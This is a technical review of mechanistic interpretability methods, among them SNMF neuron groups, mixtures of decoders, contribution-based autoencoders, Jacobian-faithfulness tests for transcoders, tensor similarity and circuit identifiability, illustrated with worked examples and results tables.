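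Some terms in a transcoder's local map come from neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that, in transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, 78% of the neurons had at least one matching feature when the dictionary had 32,000 features, and 93% did when it had 256,000. But in another transcoder for that layer, a matching feature was typically active only about a third as often as its neuron, so the neuron and transcoder descriptions can share a direction but include it on different tokens.

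The table lists what determines the terms or axes in each method. The middle column is based on the methods' published definitions and objectives, and the last column applies these to "not good" by direct calculation. For methods that learn from data, the last column gives a solution that fits the objective, but training might not find it.

| Method | What selects the terms or axes | Result for "not good" |
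|---|---|---|
| Neurons | The trained weights | Two neurons or one, depending on the layer |
| Eigenvectors | Perpendicular directions for a chosen output, largest eigenvalues first | (1, 1) and (1, −1) for both layers |
| Singular vectors of a reading matrix | Perpendicular directions, largest singular values first | No fixed directions in the two-neuron layer, because its singular values are equal |
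| CP decomposition | The fewest rank-one terms that rebuild the tensor | Two terms for the two-neuron layer, in more than one way; one term for the other |
| Vocabulary | The model's own token vectors | One entry linking "not", "good" and "bad" |
| Sparse autoencoder | Few active features that rebuild the activations | "Not" and "good", or "not" and "not good", depending on the text |
| Jacobian sparse autoencoder | The same on both sides of the layer, with few large slopes between features | "Not good" as one input feature, which needs one slope instead of two |
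| Transcoder | Few active features that rebuild the layer's output | One feature, active only on "not good" |
| Parameter decomposition | Few important pieces per input, with the others removable in any combination | In the two-neuron layer, separate pieces for "not" and "good" that each span both neurons |

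## Methods that join two approaches

Each method chooses its units by its own rule, such as keeping few features active or using few rank-one terms, and researchers can combine these rules. For example, Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized a transcoder's encoders from neurons, and Pearce and colleagues used SAE directions as axes for a bilinear layer's tensor. Other methods combine rules in the definition of a unit.

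### Features made of neurons

A polysemantic neuron can have a clear role as part of a group. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, three mixed neurons together picked out the word "red". Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, look for such groups by factoring activations. They run the model on a set of texts and record the activations of an MLP layer's neurons at every token. These become the columns of a matrix A, which they approximate as

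A ≈ ZY.

Each column of Z is a feature, which assigns a weight to every neuron. Each column of Y holds the strengths of the features at one token. Strengths can't be negative, so the method can add features but not subtract them. The weights in Z can be negative because gated neurons can have negative activations, which is why the method is called semi-nonnegative matrix factorization (SNMF). A feature writes to the stream along the sum of the neurons' writing vectors, weighted by the feature's weights in Z.

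The algorithm starts from random values and repeats three steps. With Y fixed, it finds the best Z by least squares:

Z = AYᵀ(YYᵀ + λI)⁻¹,

where the small constant λ keeps the inverse stable. With Z fixed, it multiplies each entry of Y by the matching entry of

√(([ZᵀA]₊ + [ZᵀZ]₋Y) / ([ZᵀA]₋ + [ZᵀZ]₊Y)).

The subscript + keeps the positive entries of a matrix, and the subscript − keeps the absolute values of the negative entries. Finally, the algorithm keeps the largest 1% of the weights in each feature (5% for GPT-2 small) and sets the rest to zero. This leaves each feature in Llama 3.1 8B with about 143 of the layer's 14,336 neurons.

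In a simple example of the second step, a single feature has weights (2, 1), a token has activations (4, 2) and the starting strength is 1. ZᵀA is 10 and ZᵀZ is 5, so the first factor is √(10/5), which raises the strength to 1.41. The next factor is √(10/7.07), which raises it to 1.68. The strength approaches 2, where the factor is 1 and the reconstruction is exact. The factors are never negative, so the strengths can't become negative.

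Inserting a matrix and its inverse between Z and Y would usually make some strengths negative or spread a feature over too many neurons, so the two constraints narrow the choice of Z and Y but don't guarantee a single answer. Shafran and colleagues note that different starting values may lead to different solutions, and they did not compare ways of choosing the starting values.

Unlike an SAE, SNMF has no encoder. Y directly shows which tokens a feature came from, but only for the texts in the factorization. For a new text, one has to solve for the feature strengths again or use another measure of how well the text matches each feature.

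### Detecting and steering concepts

Shafran and colleagues extracted between 100 and 400 features per layer in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B and GPT-2 small, using only 200 sentences that GPT-4o-mini wrote to illustrate 20 concepts. They compared these features with those of public SAEs trained on MLP outputs, and with those of 100-feature SAEs that they trained on the same sentences.

The first test measured whether a feature responds to the concept in its description. GPT-4o-mini wrote five sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones. For each sentence, the researchers took the highest cosine similarity between the feature and the activations at any token. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the average for the fitting sentences to the average for the neutral ones, so it is positive if the feature matches the fitting sentences better. More than three quarters of SNMF features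 had positive scores in most layers. SNMF generally scored at least as high as the public SAEs, and it scored higher than the small ones.

The small SAEs are a weak baseline. Many of their features died under training for sparsity, and the researchers expect that more tuning would improve them. The public SAEs are a stronger baseline, but cosine similarity ignores their activation thresholds. The public SAEs also had to cover general text, while SNMF had to describe only 200 sentences.

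The second test measured steering. The researchers gave the model the prompt "I think that" and amplified a feature or its negative at seven strengths. They set each strength by how much it changed the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence, so that no method could score higher just by using a stronger intervention. GPT-4o-mini scored the continuations for fluency and for how clearly they expressed the concept, and the researchers kept the best result for each feature. SNMF did better than both kinds of SAE at every layer tested in Llama and Gemma. It often matched or beat difference-in-means, which requires someone to name a concept first, then subtracts the average activation on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about that concept.

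In later layers, each feature's description came from the tokens its direction promotes, so a good steering score there partly confirms what could already be read from the unembedding matrix. This is also true of the SAE features, so it doesn't explain why SNMF scored higher. The results are good evidence that groups of neurons can steer a model's text, but covering a whole layer would probably take thousands of features, and Shafran and colleagues tested fewer than 500.

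### Neurons shared by the days of the week

The weekday example shows how such groups overlap. Shafran and colleagues obtained one feature for each day of the week from sentences about units of time. All seven features shared a core of neurons, Saturday and Sunday shared additional ones, and each day also had some of its own. In GPT-2 Large, they amplified the core and then each day's own neurons, and measured how the logits of the seven days changed.

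| Neurons amplified | Change for the same day | Change for the other days |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's own | 2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| Tuesday's own | 0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Wednesday's own | 2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
| Thursday's own | 4.5 | −1.7 to 0.6 |
| Friday's own | 1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Saturday's own | 2.4 | −0.7 to 0.7 |
| Sunday's own | 2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |
| Shared core | 4.7 to 6.0 for all seven days | |

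The core makes a weekday more likely, and the other neurons help decide which one. Tuesday's neurons do this mostly by suppressing the other days. They raise "Tuesday" by only 0.5 but leave it at least 2.7 ahead of every other day, so a list of the tokens they promote would miss most of their effect. The two exceptions to the pattern of suppression are that Thursday's neurons slightly raise "Wednesday" and Saturday's slightly raise "Sunday". Each group favours its own day, so the seven groups also serve as controls for one another.

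The researchers then applied SNMF to the features, reducing the number of features at each step. Features for individual days merged into groups such as the middle and the end of the week, and these merged into a general feature for days. This is feature splitting in reverse. Shafran and colleagues suggest that when a larger SAE splits a feature, the split may reflect how the model combines neurons rather than a side effect of SAE training. The resulting tree is weak evidence for this on its own, because reducing the number of features would force some merging whatever the model does. The steering results are stronger evidence, because they show that the shared and separate neurons have the effects the tree implies. On this account, a "weekday" feature and a "Tuesday" feature can both be correct, since they describe overlapping groups of neurons.

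### A linear map for each unit

SNMF changes what a feature consists of, but each feature still writes along one direction. The same is true of a transcoder, so with 32 active features its output has to lie in the 32-dimensional space that their decoder directions span. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, suspected that this limit makes transcoders inaccurate. Their Mixture of Decoders (MxD) replaces each direction with a matrix, called an expert:

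output = a₁W₁z + a₂W₂z + … + a_N W_N z, where z = φ(Ex).

The vector z is an ordinary hidden layer, as wide as the original one. The coefficients aₙ come from a gate that computes one linear function of x per expert and keeps only the K largest values, as a TopK transcoder does with its features.

Storing a separate matrix for each expert would be impractical. In Llama 3.2 3B, about 86,000 experts would take 2.16 trillion parameters for one layer. The experts therefore share a matrix D, and each has only a vector cₙ of its own:

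Wₙ = diag(cₙ) D,

where diag(cₙ) has the entries of cₙ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Stacking the experts gives a third-order tensor, and this formula is a CP decomposition of it with one term per stream coordinate. The layer then needs 604 million parameters, the same as the transcoder in the comparison.

For example, suppose D has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and an expert has c = (2, 1). The expert's matrix then has rows (2, 2) and (1, −1). It turns z = (1, 0) into (2, 1), and z = (0, 1) into (2, −1), so the expert writes in different directions on different inputs. Multiplying D by diag(c) can't lower its rank unless c contains a zero. In the trained layers, the experts had about 99% of the highest possible rank.

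However, full rank doesn't mean that an expert can be any matrix. Each one has only as many numbers of its own as a transcoder feature's decoder direction. Summing the active experts gives

output = (a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … + a_N c_N) ⊙ (Dz),

which is an ordinary MLP layer whose output coordinates a sparse code rescales. This rescaling depends on the basis of the residual stream. If one rotated the stream, the layer could generally no longer express the same experts. Even if some stream coordinates are special, that is not a reason to expect features to act by rescaling them.

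Oldfield and colleagues also show that the hidden layer of a gated MLP has a similar form. Each neuron's gate value is the coefficient of a rank-one matrix that computes only that neuron's second reading. An MxD's experts have a higher rank, and its coefficients are sparse.

### Accuracy at a given sparsity

Oldfield and colleagues trained 108 replacement layers, including the transcoders for comparison, in GPT-2 (124 million parameters), two Pythia models and Llama 3.2 3B. They trained each one on 480 million tokens to reproduce an MLP layer's output. At every K, the language model's prediction loss was lower with an MxD than with a transcoder of the same size. MxDs also beat skip transcoders, which add a linear shortcut from input to output. At the smallest values of K, the MxDs' reconstruction error was as little as a tenth of the transcoders'.

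The difference is visible in generated text. For eight prompts, the researchers compared the opening words of the original model's continuation with those produced after replacing a layer with an MxD or a transcoder. In Pythia-410M, the opening words matched for seven prompts with the MxD and three with the transcoder. In GPT-2, they matched for four with the MxD and none with the transcoder.

These comparisons hold K equal, but K is the number of active hidden units in a transcoder and only the number of active experts in an MxD, where the hidden layer z stays dense. An MxD could even copy the original layer perfectly at K = 1, without explaining anything about it, by using the same E and D and keeping one expert always active with a coefficient of 1 and a c of all ones.

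Training moved partly in this direction, since the MxDs learned a shared expert that performs a common base transformation. In early tests, preventing this reduced accuracy only slightly, so the shared expert alone doesn't explain the result. The dense hidden layer probably matters more. Oldfield and colleagues also tested lower-rank experts that take a dense hidden layer as input. Accuracy fell as rank decreased, but these experts still did far better than transcoders.

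Individual experts do activate for particular kinds of text. On 24 text classification tasks, such as identifying the topic of a news article, the best expert did about as well as the best transcoder feature. On ten tasks about the person named in a text, MxDs did slightly worse than transcoders on average. When the researchers steered GPT-2 and other models with individual units, language-model judges found that the trade-off between fluency and a recognisable theme was similar for both methods.

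It is harder to tell what an active expert contributes. Unlike a transcoder feature, an expert has no fixed output direction that researchers can project onto the vocabulary or use in an attribution graph, because its output depends on thousands of dense hidden values. An MxD therefore gains accuracy by leaving part of the layer as hard to interpret as before.

### Learning from contributions

SAEs, SNMF and transcoders find patterns in how strongly units respond or what a layer outputs. A unit can respond strongly and still have little effect on the model's prediction. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) therefore train a sparse autoencoder on the units' contributions to the prediction, a method they call CODEC.

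The simplest way to compute a unit's contribution is to multiply its activation by the gradient of the chosen output with respect to that activation. If the output is 3h₁ − 2h₂ and the activations are (1, 4), the contributions are 3 and −8. The second unit is more active, but it lowers the output. The main experiments used integrated gradients with ten steps, which gives contributions that approximately add up to the output's change from a baseline. The autoencoder then learns modes, which are groups of units that tend to raise the output together.

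Almost all the evidence comes from vision. Melander and colleagues applied CODEC to ResNet-50, an image classifier, using 50,000 images and the logit of the model's top class as the output. Modes learned from contributions correlated better with image classes than modes learned from activations, especially in the middle layers. This isn't very surprising, because the gradient of the top logit already depends on which class the model predicts.

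Removing units is a better test. For the class "black widow", the researchers removed the 2% of channels (filters applied across the image) that ranked highest in the two best-matching modes. Accuracy on black widows fell sharply, while other classes were largely unaffected. In general, they could disable a class by removing fewer channels when they chose the channels by their contributions rather than their activations.

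In the residual stream and attention layers of ViT-B, a transformer for images, activation modes correlated better with image classes than contribution modes did. But in the deeper half of the model, removing the stream coordinates that activation modes highlighted hurt other classes more than the intended one. Removing the coordinates that contribution modes highlighted did affect the intended class. So the units that best indicate a class are not always those that the model uses to predict it. The effects were weaker than in ResNet-50, particularly in MLP layers, where removing a whole layer lowered accuracy by only about 10%.

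Melander and colleagues also applied CODEC to small networks that predict the responses of cells in the retina. For language models, they only timed the calculation of contributions in Gemma-3n, which has 5.44 billion parameters. An input of 128 tokens took about 0.7 seconds with a single gradient and 8 seconds with integrated gradients. They did not train an autoencoder on the results, so they showed only that the method's first step is feasible. Arora and colleagues had calculated similar scores for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, but used them to choose neurons for particular tasks, not to learn groups that recur across texts.

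The choice of output would matter in a language model. If the output were the logit of "Tuesday", neurons that mainly suppress other days would seem unimportant. The reported modes also cover only positive contributions. An output that compares two logits would attribute more to the neurons that suppress other days, and Melander and colleagues found that contrastive outputs worked similarly well in ResNet-50. But a language model also stores information for later tokens, such as the length of the current line, which an analysis of contributions to the next token alone could miss.

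### Tensorized and bilinear autoencoders

Hamreras and colleagues propose factoring the encoder and decoder matrices of an SAE into networks of small tensors. The features for "red" and "blue" might then share a tensor for colour and differ only in another. This would build a hierarchy into the dictionary, much like the one that Shafran and colleagues found among weekday neurons.

Their experiments, on a handwritten-digit classifier with one tensor-factored layer, did not test this idea. For each of the layer's 32 internal channels, they took the 100 images with the highest values and the 100 with the lowest, and kept whichever set had the larger share of a single digit. On average, that digit made up 83% of the set. The average was 93% for an ordinary pair of linear layers with the same internal width and almost identical accuracy, so factoring the weights did not by itself make the channels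 more selective.

The same experiment shows how much a count of polysemantic units depends on the definition. A channel counted as responding to a digit if its average value for that digit was far enough from the mean across digits. With a threshold of one standard deviation, nearly 99% of active channels responded to several digits, but with a threshold of two, every channel that still responded did so to only one.

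In a bilinear autoencoder, each encoder unit would multiply two linear functions of the activations, (l·x)(r·x). The outputs of two such units can add up to x₁² + x₂², the squared distance from the origin in a plane. If the days of the week lie on a circle around the origin, this sum is the same for every day, so it could represent "day of the week" rather than a particular day. An ordinary SAE needs several directions to cover the circle.

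Products of this kind can't distinguish x from −x, so the autoencoder would also need linear terms, or would have to reconstruct products of coordinates instead of the coordinates. The algebra shows what the units could represent, but not that training on a language model's activations would find interpretable units.

| Method | Unit | Constraint | Data needed | Tested scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
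| SNMF | A weighted group of neurons | No negative strengths, and few neurons per feature | Neuron activations, here on 200 sentences | Up to Llama 3.1 8B, with 100–400 features per layer |
| Mixture of Decoders | A linear map that rescales a shared matrix | Few active experts per token, but a dense hidden layer | A layer's inputs and outputs, here on 480 million tokens | Up to Llama 3.2 3B, with about 86,000 experts |
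| CODEC | A group of units that raise an output together | Few active modes per input | Activations and gradients, here on 50,000 images | ResNet-50, ViT-B and retina models; only timing on a language model |
| Tensorized SAE | A dictionary feature built from shared tensors | Few active features, and small links between tensors | Activations, as for an ordinary SAE | Proposal only |

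## Testing whether two descriptions agree, and proposals for a common theory

To combine two methods or choose between them, researchers need a way to tell whether the methods describe the same computation. The usual check is to replace part of the model with a description and compare the outputs with the original model's. For example, *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) used transcoders to look for circuits in models of four sizes and found that the smallest model lacked one kind of circuit. With the transcoders in place, that model's most likely token stayed the same 98.7% of the time, and the paper took this to rule out poor transcoders as the explanation. But a transcoder can match every output and still leave out a step that the model performs, so agreement on outputs doesn't rule out that explanation.

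### A transcoder that memorises one input

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a very simple case of this. The original network outputs the absolute value of each input coordinate, using two ReLU neurons per coordinate:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Each coordinate of the training data is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly the original neurons. Olah then made 5% of the data a single repeated input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), and the transcoder learned an additional feature that contributes

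p ReLU(λ p·x − b).

With λ = 1 and b = 2, for instance, this feature has an activation of 1 on p and is off unless the first three coordinates add up to more than 2. The ordinary features for those coordinates shifted so that they no longer activated on p. One feature is now active on p instead of three, which lowers the sparsity penalty. The output on p is still right, but the original network does not treat p specially. Olah found that such features depend on the product of how often the input repeats and how strongly training rewards sparsity.

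The original network and the memorising feature respond differently to a small change in the input. If the first coordinate of p drops from 1 to 0.9, the network lowers only the first output, while the feature lowers all three. On these three coordinates, the network's Jacobian is the identity matrix and the feature's is a matrix of ones, so their Jacobian alignment is only 0.58.

Olah therefore added a penalty for the squared difference between the two Jacobians. Computing the Jacobians would take a lot of computation, so the penalty compares their products with random vectors, which gives the same result on average, up to a constant. The penalty removed the memorising feature, although some of the other features remained slightly wrong. A transcoder could still reduce the penalty artificially with features that have large weights and very negative biases, because these change the slope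 while barely activating.

A perfect match may not be desirable. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large singular value for that feature and nine small ones for other things the neurons help to represent. A good transcoder should leave out those nine. The ideal alignment is therefore surely less than 1, but its value is otherwise unclear, which makes the alignment of about 0.3 that Shabalin and Piotrowski measured in Gemma hard to judge. Olah describes the note as preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in its claims.

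### A cross-layer transcoder that skips a step

An ordinary transcoder can depart from the model only to a limited extent, because it has to reproduce each layer's output from that layer's input in a single nonlinear step. A cross-layer transcoder can depart further, since features at earlier layers can supply the output of a later one. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, by Lange and colleagues (2026), tested whether training leads to such departures, using a toy model with a hand-set circuit.

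The model has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each 1 or −1, and checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d. Its first layer has four neurons, such as ReLU(a − b − 1), which is 1 if a is 1 and b is −1, and 0 otherwise. One second-layer neuron adds the four results, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so it is active only if both pairs differ. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly, but the eight features that activated were all at the first layer and worked as a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the four input combinations for which the answer is yes, and wrote the second layer's output directly. The original model cannot give the right answer without its second-layer neuron. Separate transcoders for each layer did find the second step.

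The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. One common version depends on the length of the vector formed by joining all of a feature's decoder directions. At a given activation, a feature that writes to two layers with length 1 in each therefore gets a penalty of √2, about 1.41, whereas two separate features would get a total of 2. With TopK, writing to another layer adds no penalty.

Lange and colleagues also found signs of the problem in real models. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while separate transcoders had similar numbers at every layer. In Gemma-2 2B, they studied a passage of the MIT software licence in which the next word is "sell". Separate transcoders found features for lists of present-tense verbs, and steering against those features made the model predict "selling". These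 features also activated on 11 of 20 new texts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. The cross-layer transcoder had no matching features, and its graph suggested that the model had memorised the licence.

Nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma, and a lookup table is an easy shortcut when a toy model has only 16 possible inputs. The steering result is still evidence against the memorisation account, because it shows that general features for verbs affect the prediction.

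### Comparing functions through their weights

A comparison that covers every possible input can't miss a difference just because the test data lacks it. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues propose such a comparison for models built from bilinear layers and bilinear attention. Each model is a tensor applied to several copies of its input, so one can symmetrise the two tensors, A and B, and calculate their cosine similarity:

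similarity = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖).

For example, the interaction matrices of the two layers that computed "not good" have a cosine similarity of 0.71 before symmetrisation and 1 after it. The symmetrised similarity is 1 exactly when one model's function is a positive multiple of the other's. For deep models, the calculation proceeds layer by layer without building the full tensor.

In their experiments, the researchers use a slightly different inner product, the average product of the two models' outputs over random inputs with independent, normally distributed coordinates. They calculate this average from the weights with a formula, without sampling. Using this version can change similarity scores below 1. For example, the functions x₁² and x₂² have symmetrised tensors that don't overlap, so their similarity is 0 by the first version. But the average of x₁²x₂² is 1 and the average of x₁⁴ is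 3, so their similarity is ⅓ by the second. A score of ⅓ therefore can't be read as the share of a mechanism that two models have in common.

The researchers tested the measure by planting a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour only when a trigger is present. They took a one-layer network that had learned to read house numbers from photographs and trained it further on data in which 10% of the images had a small black diamond in the upper right corner and the label 9. The network then answered 9 for 96% of images with the diamond, while its accuracy on clean test images remained at 81%. They compared copies of the network saved before and after the attack. The separation in the table is the average similarity between copies from the same period minus the average similarity between copies from different periods.

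| What the comparison uses | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Weight matrices, entry by entry | 0.15 |
| Whole tensor | 0.24 |
| Part of the tensor for the digit 9 | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

The tensor reveals the change without any images, and the part for the digit 9 shows which output the attack affected. Someone who already knew the trigger would do better to test the outputs directly. The experiment is also easier than a real audit, because the researchers had clean copies from before the attack. A drop in similarity shows that the function has changed, but it doesn't show whether the change is a backdoor or which weights cause it.

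Tensor similarity also works on a small language model, a two-layer transformer with bilinear attention. The researchers compared copies of the model from 101 points in training. Other measures mainly separated the earliest copies from the rest, while tensor similarity showed several distinct phases. How closely the model matched the statistics of short word sequences also kept changing through most of training, which is consistent with the later phases being real. This is weaker evidence than the backdoor test because the researchers had no planted change to check against.

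Two models can have a similarity of 1 and still take different steps. One two-layer model could compute x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ and then multiply them, while another computes x₁x₃ and x₂x₄ first. Both end with x₁x₂x₃x₄, so their similarity is 1, but their first layers have a similarity of 0. Detecting a skipped or rearranged step would require comparing the models part by part. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues suggest comparing individual paths through a model as a next step. Their guarantee also doesn't cover most current language models, whose nonlinearities aren't polynomials.

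### The shortest description

A test of agreement doesn't tell researchers which units to use. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), written by about thirty researchers from more than a dozen organisations, lists what the field had yet to solve. According to Shi and colleagues, the list covers problems with the methods themselves, including the limitations of sparse dictionary learning, as well as their use for specific goals and socio-technical questions. The contributors include people with competing ideas about the right units, such as Atticus Geiger, who works on causal abstraction, and Sharkey and Bushnaq, who work on parameter decomposition.

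One idea is to choose whichever description takes the fewest bits. Communicating activations through a dictionary means sending the dictionary once and then, for each input, sending which features are active and how strongly. Suppose each input combines one of three colours with one of three shapes, and features are either on or off. With nine features, one for each combination, identifying the active feature takes log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. With six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, identifying the two active features takes 2 log₂ 3 bits, which is the same, but the dictionary has three fewer directions to send. The shorter description therefore keeps colour and shape separate, whereas a sparsity penalty favours the nine combinations.

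However, this assumes that the recipient knows that every input has one colour and one shape. If they know only that two of the six features are active, there are 15 possible pairs, and specifying one takes 3.91 bits. If each direction has 1,000 coordinates of 16 bits, the three additional directions in the nine-feature dictionary take up 48,000 bits, so that dictionary gives the shorter total description after about 65,000 inputs. Which description is shortest therefore depends on the encoding and on how much data it has to cover.

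*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applies the idea to weights. Its description of an input consists of a list of the important subcomponents and the subcomponents themselves. Bushnaq and colleagues also use description length to group subcomponents into larger components that span several matrices. Naming two subcomponents as one shortens the description if they are usually important at the same token position. This grouping can miss a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent that work together from different positions. The researchers rarely needed to group subcomponents, because most were already readable on their own. Their readability is some evidence for the objective used to find them, but it doesn't show that bits are the right measure, since the objective also requires unimportant subcomponents to be removable in any combination.

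Bushnaq and colleagues themselves raise the main objection, that a short list of weights is not the same as a short account of what the model computes with them. Their attribution graphs show how strongly one subcomponent influences another, but one can't calculate the model's output from these graphs alone. A full explanation would be a graph that one could run to get that output. Bushnaq and colleagues also suggest that a single decomposition could give descriptions of several lengths, by predicting how much error one would have to tolerate before dropping each subcomponent. The shortest description would then depend on the accuracy required.

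### Variables in an algorithm

Causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues developed, starts from a proposed algorithm instead of a set of units. The researcher matches each variable in the algorithm to a part of the network, such as a neuron or a subspace. To test a match, they run the network on one input but set that part to the value it takes on another input. If the match is correct, the network's output should change exactly as the algorithm's output would if its variable took the corresponding value.

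The absolute-value network shows what this test can do. For inputs a and b that are 0 or 1, apply it to a − b:

output = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a).

If any output above ½ counts as true, this network computes XOR, which is true when a and b differ. One algorithm for XOR checks "a but not b" and "b but not a", and returns true if either holds. Each check matches one neuron, and every swap gives the right result. Another algorithm checks "a or b" and "a and b", and returns true if the first holds and the second doesn't. Its answers are always correct, so comparing outputs can't rule it out, but the network can't be using it. Both neurons are 0 on the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the hidden layer can't represent the two checks, whose results differ between these inputs.

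This framework can also apply to any unit, since a variable can correspond to a neuron, a dictionary feature or a direction. Among the experiments described so far, one on addition in Llama 3.1 8B supports it best. Feucht and colleagues swapped the part of the residual stream that carries a sum, and the model's answer changed as predicted.

But more than one algorithm can pass the test. A third one has a single variable, "a and b differ", which matches the whole hidden layer. Swapping the layer always gives the right result, but the algorithm doesn't describe how the network works out whether a and b differ. Causal abstraction can rule out a false account of the steps, but deciding how many steps an account should include requires a further rule.

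### Codes over neurons and sets of inputs

Two other proposals look different but turn out to be closely related. One treats a feature as a code, a particular combination of neurons, so that a polysemantic neuron is simply part of several codes. The other treats a concept as the set of inputs to which it applies. In this small example, each neuron is polysemantic:

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
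|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | On | On | Off |
| Lion | On | Off | On |
| Car | Off | On | On |

Each row gives a code, so neurons 1 and 2 together mean "tiger". Each column gives a set. Neuron 1 covers the two big cats, and neuron 2 covers tigers and cars, a set with no everyday name. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) connect the two readings by mapping any set of inputs to the units that are active on all of them, and any set of units to the inputs on which all are active. Applying the first map and then the second gives the smallest set the units can pick out that contains all the original inputs. If this set is larger than the original, the units can't represent that concept exactly. On this view, whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends on which sets people have names for.

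Codes allow a layer to represent many more features than it has neurons. With 100 neurons and at most two per code, there are 5,050 possible codes. The weekday features of Shafran and colleagues, which share some neurons and differ in others, are good evidence that language models use overlapping groups of neurons. But codes interfere with each other. If a picture contains both a tiger and a lion, all three neurons are on, so a car could be there too. Adler and Shavit also proved in 2024, as Shi and colleagues describe, that for certain families of sparse logical tasks, a network of fixed depth needs more neurons to compute the answers than a layer needs to store them. A layer can therefore make use of fewer codes than are available.

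Treating concepts as sets lets us define precisely what it means to learn one. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three standards. A group of units detects a concept if all of them are active on every example of it. The group separates the concept if it also has at least one unit off for each other input in the data. It approximates the concept if it also excludes most of the surrounding space where there is no data.

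These definitions imply limits on what ReLU dictionaries can represent. Each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so the region where several are active together always includes the straight line between any two of its points. Suppose the inputs are the numbers −1, 0 and 1. No single feature can separate 0 from the others, but two can, with one active above −½ and the other below ½. No group of features that must all be active can separate −1 and 1 from 0, because 0 lies between them. So a larger dictionary can't always give each concept its own group of active features. This may be a particular problem when a specific concept is surrounded by the rest of a broader one.

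Zhang and colleagues' theorems show which concepts a dictionary could represent, but not which ones it will learn in training. Describing a unit by the set of inputs that activate it also leaves out the unit's effects. Two neurons with the same reading weights and opposite writing vectors are active on the same inputs, yet their outputs cancel. A theory based on sets of inputs could help organise interpretations of what activates a unit, but it would also need to include the unit's effects to explain a computation.

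### When several explanations pass the same test

All four proposals could still leave more than one acceptable explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, compare this with identifiability in statistics, which is whether data can determine a model's parameters uniquely. They studied networks that computed simple logical functions such as XOR and were small enough for them to check every candidate explanation. They found four kinds of ambiguity: several circuits can reproduce the same behaviour, one circuit can have several interpretations, several algorithms can pass the swap test on one network, and one algorithm can match different parts of that network.

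*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives an example in which more than one circuit can count as minimal. The network has two inputs and combines five components by XOR. One component equals x₂, two equal x₁, and two equal x₁ XOR x₂. The two equal pairs cancel, so the output is x₂. Keeping only the first component gives the same output, as does keeping one component from each pair, since x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂) is x₂. The first circuit is smaller, but nothing can be removed from the second without changing its output. The full network also passes a weaker test of minimality, because removing any single component changes the output. A search that deletes one component at a time would stop there and find neither of the smaller circuits.

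Scale may make this worse. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* trained small networks on logical tasks and found that wider hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly associated with having a unique circuit. Both studies used tiny networks, where an exhaustive search is possible. Language models must handle far more varied inputs, which might rule out some of the equivalent circuits. But dictionaries and parameter decompositions differ between random seeds, which suggests that language models have a similar problem.

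Méloux and colleagues discuss explanatory pluralism, the view that the same phenomenon can have several valid explanations. On this view, finding more than one explanation is a problem only if one expects a single answer. Different questions seem to need different units. Changing how a model completes emoticons requires a piece of a weight matrix to edit. Finding a concept that nobody has named yet requires a dictionary learned from activations, and checking whether two bilinear models ever behave differently requires the whole tensor.

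This reply works well for neurons and eigenvectors in a bilinear layer, since both give the same output for every input and one can use whichever is more convenient. It doesn't work for the two accounts of the software licence in Gemma. If general verb features contribute to the prediction of "sell", an account based only on memorisation is wrong, whatever question it was meant to answer. Olah separates these cases by asking first whether a description captures the model's real mechanisms, and then whether it does so in the simplest way. A description that gets the mechanisms wrong can mislead people about what the model will do on new inputs, whereas an unnecessarily complex one is harder to understand.

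Some apparent disagreements also come from claims of different strength. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels, from its presence in the activations to an explanation of the model's computation. A successful probe supports a claim near the bottom of this scale. Supporting a claim near the top requires changing the feature and measuring the effect on behaviour. If a probe finds a concept in one direction and an intervention shows that the model uses another direction, both results can be correct.
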